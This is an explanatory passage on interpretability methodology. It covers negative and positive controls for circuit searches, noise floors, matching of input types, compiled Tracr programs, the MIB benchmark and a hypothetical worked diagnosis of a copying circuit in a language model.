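A negative control measures how large a difference appears when the mechanism has not changed. The simplest one repeats the search on the same prompts. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement, ACDC returned different edges in all five models, and the number of edges rose from 88 to 99 in Pythia-160M.

On the paper's copying task, overlap within a frequency band differed from overlap between bands by only 0.5 to 1.6 times the standard deviation between repeated searches. The paper recommends at least three searches, and five for models with a billion or more parameters. Keeping only the edges that most searches return raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

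CEAP, a search method from Wu and colleagues, reduces this variation. They compared it with EAP-IG on four samples of 1,000 prompts each. CEAP's circuits overlapped more from sample to sample and were about equally faithful, so some of the variation in EAP-IG's circuits must come from the method rather than the model.

Changing the settings of a circuit search can alter the circuit it finds more than changing the prompts does. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the year-completion task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two combinations of averaging and patching methods. The resulting circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared only three of their 35 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.09. Yet their predictions differed from the full model's about equally often, on 20% and 19% of the prompts.

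*CIRCUS* (2026) uses this sensitivity as a diagnostic by counting how often each edge survives across a range of settings and classifying the edges as core, contingent or noise. The count depends on which settings the researcher includes, and the experiments covered only short factual prompts in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

#### Noise floors

Rai and colleagues' noise floor leaves out the variation between searches, which a comparison between two circuits should include. Suppose resampling the prompts gives a standard deviation of 0.03 and repeating the search gives 0.04. If the two are independent, the combined figure is

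√(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05

A shortfall of 0.06 is twice the first figure but close to the combined figure, so it would be weak evidence that the mechanism differs.

#### Random and unrelated circuits

Random circuits of equal size provide a baseline for judging a circuit's score. Each of the 75 copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found outperformed all 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. This baseline is easy to beat because they didn't require the random edges to connect, and a broken path can't carry a signal to the output.

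A circuit from an unrelated task is a stricter control because it is connected and performs a task of its own. In three of the models, copying circuits got at most 2.2% of the subject–verb prompts right, but in Pythia-70M they got up to 17.3%, so a transfer score of 17% would mean little in that model.

#### Matching the input types

Types A and B should differ only in the property under study. Otherwise, the score could be lower on B because the model is less accurate on B, B's prompts are longer, or B's corrupted prompts are less similar to the clean ones.

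Matching can require discarding data. To give every frequency band the same word lengths, Bayat Makou and colleagues cut each band to 703 words and left the rarest one out of the main comparison because it had only 97 suitable words. They also set ACDC's threshold on the control pool, which favoured no band, and used that threshold for every band.

Distance between prompts is harder to match because no single measure of it is clearly right, but a researcher can vary it instead. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. If a circuit's scores on A and B differ at only one strength, the difference may come more from the corruption than from the input types.

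Results from different models should not be pooled in one correlation. Across all five Pythia models, circuit size correlated at 0.96 with the share of edges common to all bands, but within single models the average correlation was 0.01. The pooled correlation arises because the models differ in both quantities.

Negative results also need checking. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the small advantage of each band's own edges was no longer significant when they replaced activations with averages. But in the three biggest models, the advantage grew from 0.02 to 0.03 accuracy points to between 0.05 and 0.07. The results had become noisier, so the loss of significance is not evidence that the advantage had disappeared.

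### Positive controls with two known mechanisms

When tests find no switching, we need to know whether they would have detected it if it were there. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained the small transformers that either copy from the prompt or answer from memory. Each prompt contains a start token, a cue, six different tokens and a query that repeats one of the six. Under the first cue, the network must copy the token that followed the query's earlier occurrence. Under the second, it must ignore the six tokens and look up the query in a fixed table memorized during training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue therefore have different correct answers.

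The researchers trained ten of these networks, each with four layers and four attention heads per layer. Seven learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy. Before searching for circuits, they ablated all the attention heads after the first layer and then, separately, all the MLP layers after the first. A network passed if the first ablation lowered its accuracy by at least 50 percentage points on one rule and at most 10 on the other, and the second ablation did the reverse.

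Six of the seven networks passed. In one of them, removing the heads reduced accuracy on copying from 100% to 0% and left accuracy on the memorized rule at 100%. Removing the MLP layers reduced accuracy on the memorized rule to 20% and left copying at 99%. The seventh network failed because its memorized rule also depended on attention.

The researchers then applied the procedure they had used for word frequency. They had set the criteria for detecting a difference in advance, and all six networks met them.

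| Measure | Criterion | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer between repeated searches on the same rule | At least 0.8 | 0.999 |
| Gain from one rule's specific edges on the other rule, relative to the gain on their own | Below 0.5 | −0.06 |
| Overlap within a rule minus overlap between rules | At least 0.15 | 0.58 |

For word frequency, the second measure was 0.81 to 0.97, so the same procedure gives clearly different results when the mechanisms differ. On the other rule's prompts, circuits also chose correctly between the two rules' answers only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

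But these networks are an easy case, because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLP layers. The network the researchers excluded, in which both rules used attention, is closer to the disputed cases in language models. The control therefore supports the conclusion that common and rare words don't use entirely separate mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the procedure would detect two mechanisms that share most of their parts. The researchers also caution that the control doesn't test competition between mechanisms in pretrained models, or whether ACDC finds the correct individual edges.

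### Compiled programs

Tracr, a 2023 tool, compiles a hand-written program, such as one that counts or sorts tokens, into the weights of a transformer, so every edge in the network is known. The repository for InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, contains 129 of these programs.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction effects in 99 of the 129, meaning the effect was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction effect was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

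Tracr gives each variable in the program its own set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one variable can therefore interact with the rest of the network only if a later operation combines that variable with something else that differs between the two prompts, for example by comparing two counts.

Noising and denoising agree in most of these programs because of how Tracr builds the network. Those programs are useful for checking that the code works and that a search returns known edges, but they are too easy a test of whether a method can handle a network like GPT-2 small, where the two measures differ by more than 2 logits for name mover 9.9. The 30 programs with interactions are a better test of that.

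### What the MIB benchmark tests

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to rank interpretability methods. One of its two parts tests how well a method finds circuits. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and averages its distance from 1 across the resulting curve, so a method can't score well through a lucky choice of size. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, random circuits score 0.75 and the best methods score 0.02 to 0.03, where 0 is ideal.

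The researchers trained one network in this part to perform indirect object identification in a particular way, so its circuit is known and they could use the AUROC to measure how well each method identified the edges. Patching every edge separately gave the best faithfulness score in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but its AUROC on the known circuit was only 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random circuits and 0.81 for the best method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this slow method may have done worse because it used fewer prompts. Whatever the reason, good faithfulness in one network did not guarantee that the method would find the right edges in another.

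The second part tests whether a method can locate a particular variable, using prompts for which different variables predict different answers. In a multiple-choice question, the model might first determine the position of the right answer and then retrieve its letter. In some pairs, the second prompt changes both the position and the letters, so that the right answer might be second and labeled Q. Patching from that prompt into a question with options A to D should make the model answer B if the patch carries the position, or Q if it carries the letter.

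In Gemma-2 2B, patching the whole residual stream produced the position's answer in at most 69% of cases at any layer. Patching directions trained for this purpose raised the figure to 96%. Patching a whole vector can therefore give an intermediate result even when a more selective patch would isolate a variable. However, trained directions can also activate dormant pathways.

MIB does not test whether a circuit found on one type of input works on another. Each task has fixed pairs of prompts and one circuit at each size. The private test set for indirect objects contains new names and objects, but this is a small change compared with those Rai and colleagues made. The arithmetic task combines six sentence templates, so its circuit could merge several mechanisms without losing faithfulness. Rai and colleagues produced their merged circuits with EAP-IG, the best method overall in the circuit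 part of MIB. A high rank in MIB is a good reason to choose a search method, but it can't show which of the four readings is right.

### A worked diagnosis

In this hypothetical case, a researcher has found a circuit that copies a fact from earlier in the prompt. Type A prompts are about invented countries, such as "The capital of Zorvia is Paris. The capital of Zorvia is". Type B prompts are about real ones, such as "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of France is". Both types use the same cities and have the same length, and the model answers at least 99% of each type correctly.

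The corrupted prompts change both the country and the city, to Kelvia and Rome for type A and to Italy and Rome for type B. The score is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The last column of the table shows a second design for type B, in which the corrupted prompt changes only the city, making Rome the capital of France.

| | Type A | Type B | Type B, only the city changed |
|---|---|---|---|
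| Model on the clean prompt | 4.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Model on the corrupted prompt | −4.0 | −7.2 | −0.8 |
| Circuit alone | 3.2 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Logits that the circuit restores | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Faithfulness | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

1. The researcher first looks at the scores behind the ratio. The circuit restores 7.2 logits on both types, and faithfulness is lower on B only because the gap is 14.4 logits instead of 8. If copying were the only mechanism and ran at half strength, the model's own scores on B would be about 2 and −2, and faithfulness would stay near 0.9. Graded use therefore doesn't explain the drop.

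2. Next come the scores for single prompts. All 200 prompts of type B have a faithfulness between 0.4 and 0.6. The average does not hide two groups, but the model could still use a different mechanism on all of type B.

3. Corrupting the circuit in the clean run on B lowers the score by 7.0 logits, close to the 7.2 that the circuit restores, so interactions explain little. When the corrupted prompt changes only the city, faithfulness on B returns to 0.9. The circuit accounts for the model's response to the city in the first sentence, and the rest of the original gap must come from the name of the country. The score of 0.5 was correct, but it answered a broader question than whether the model copies.

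4. The researcher then searches for five new circuits on each type, using the original corrupted prompts. The circuits from A score 0.88 to 0.91 on A and 0.48 to 0.52 on B. Those from B score 0.89 to 0.91 on B and 0.87 to 0.90 on A. Random circuits of the same size score about 0, and the noise floor is 0.04. A mechanism that replaced copying on B would have failed on A, so a complete switch is unlikely. What B uses may be one larger mechanism or two mechanisms together.

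5. For the interchange test, the researcher takes the copying signal from a type A prompt about Oslo and inserts it into prompts about Paris. This raises "Oslo" relative to "Paris" by 7.2 logits on both types. On A, the model always changes its answer. On B, the two cities end up level on average, so the answer changes only about half the time. The copying signal has the same effect on both types, which the share of changed answers would have concealed.

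6. The circuits from B contain edges that the original circuit lacks. Corrupting these extra edges lowers the score on B by 5.8 logits, and corrupting them together with the original circuit lowers it by 12.9. The separate effects sum to 12.8, so neither set is a reserve that responds when the other is missing. On A, corrupting the extra edges lowers the score by only 0.1. Two sets of edges therefore contribute almost independently on the same prompts of type B.

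7. Finally, the researcher uses the false statement that the capital of France is Rome as an ordinary prompt. Copying predicts "Rome" and recall from memory predicts "Paris". On nearly every prompt, both logits are well above that of an unrelated city, by 4.0 for "Rome" and 3.2 for "Paris". Replacing the signals on the extra edges with those from a prompt about Zorvia lowers "Paris" but not "Rome". The extra edges carry recalled information, and the model combines it with copying on a single prompt, as mixing predicts.

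The researcher can conclude that copying runs at its usual strength on type B and that recall adds a second contribution, though the tests don't show how recall works inside the model. New prompts about real countries whose capitals the model hasn't learned would test this conclusion. On those prompts, recall should contribute nothing, and the original circuit's faithfulness should return to about 0.9 even when the corrupted prompt changes the country.
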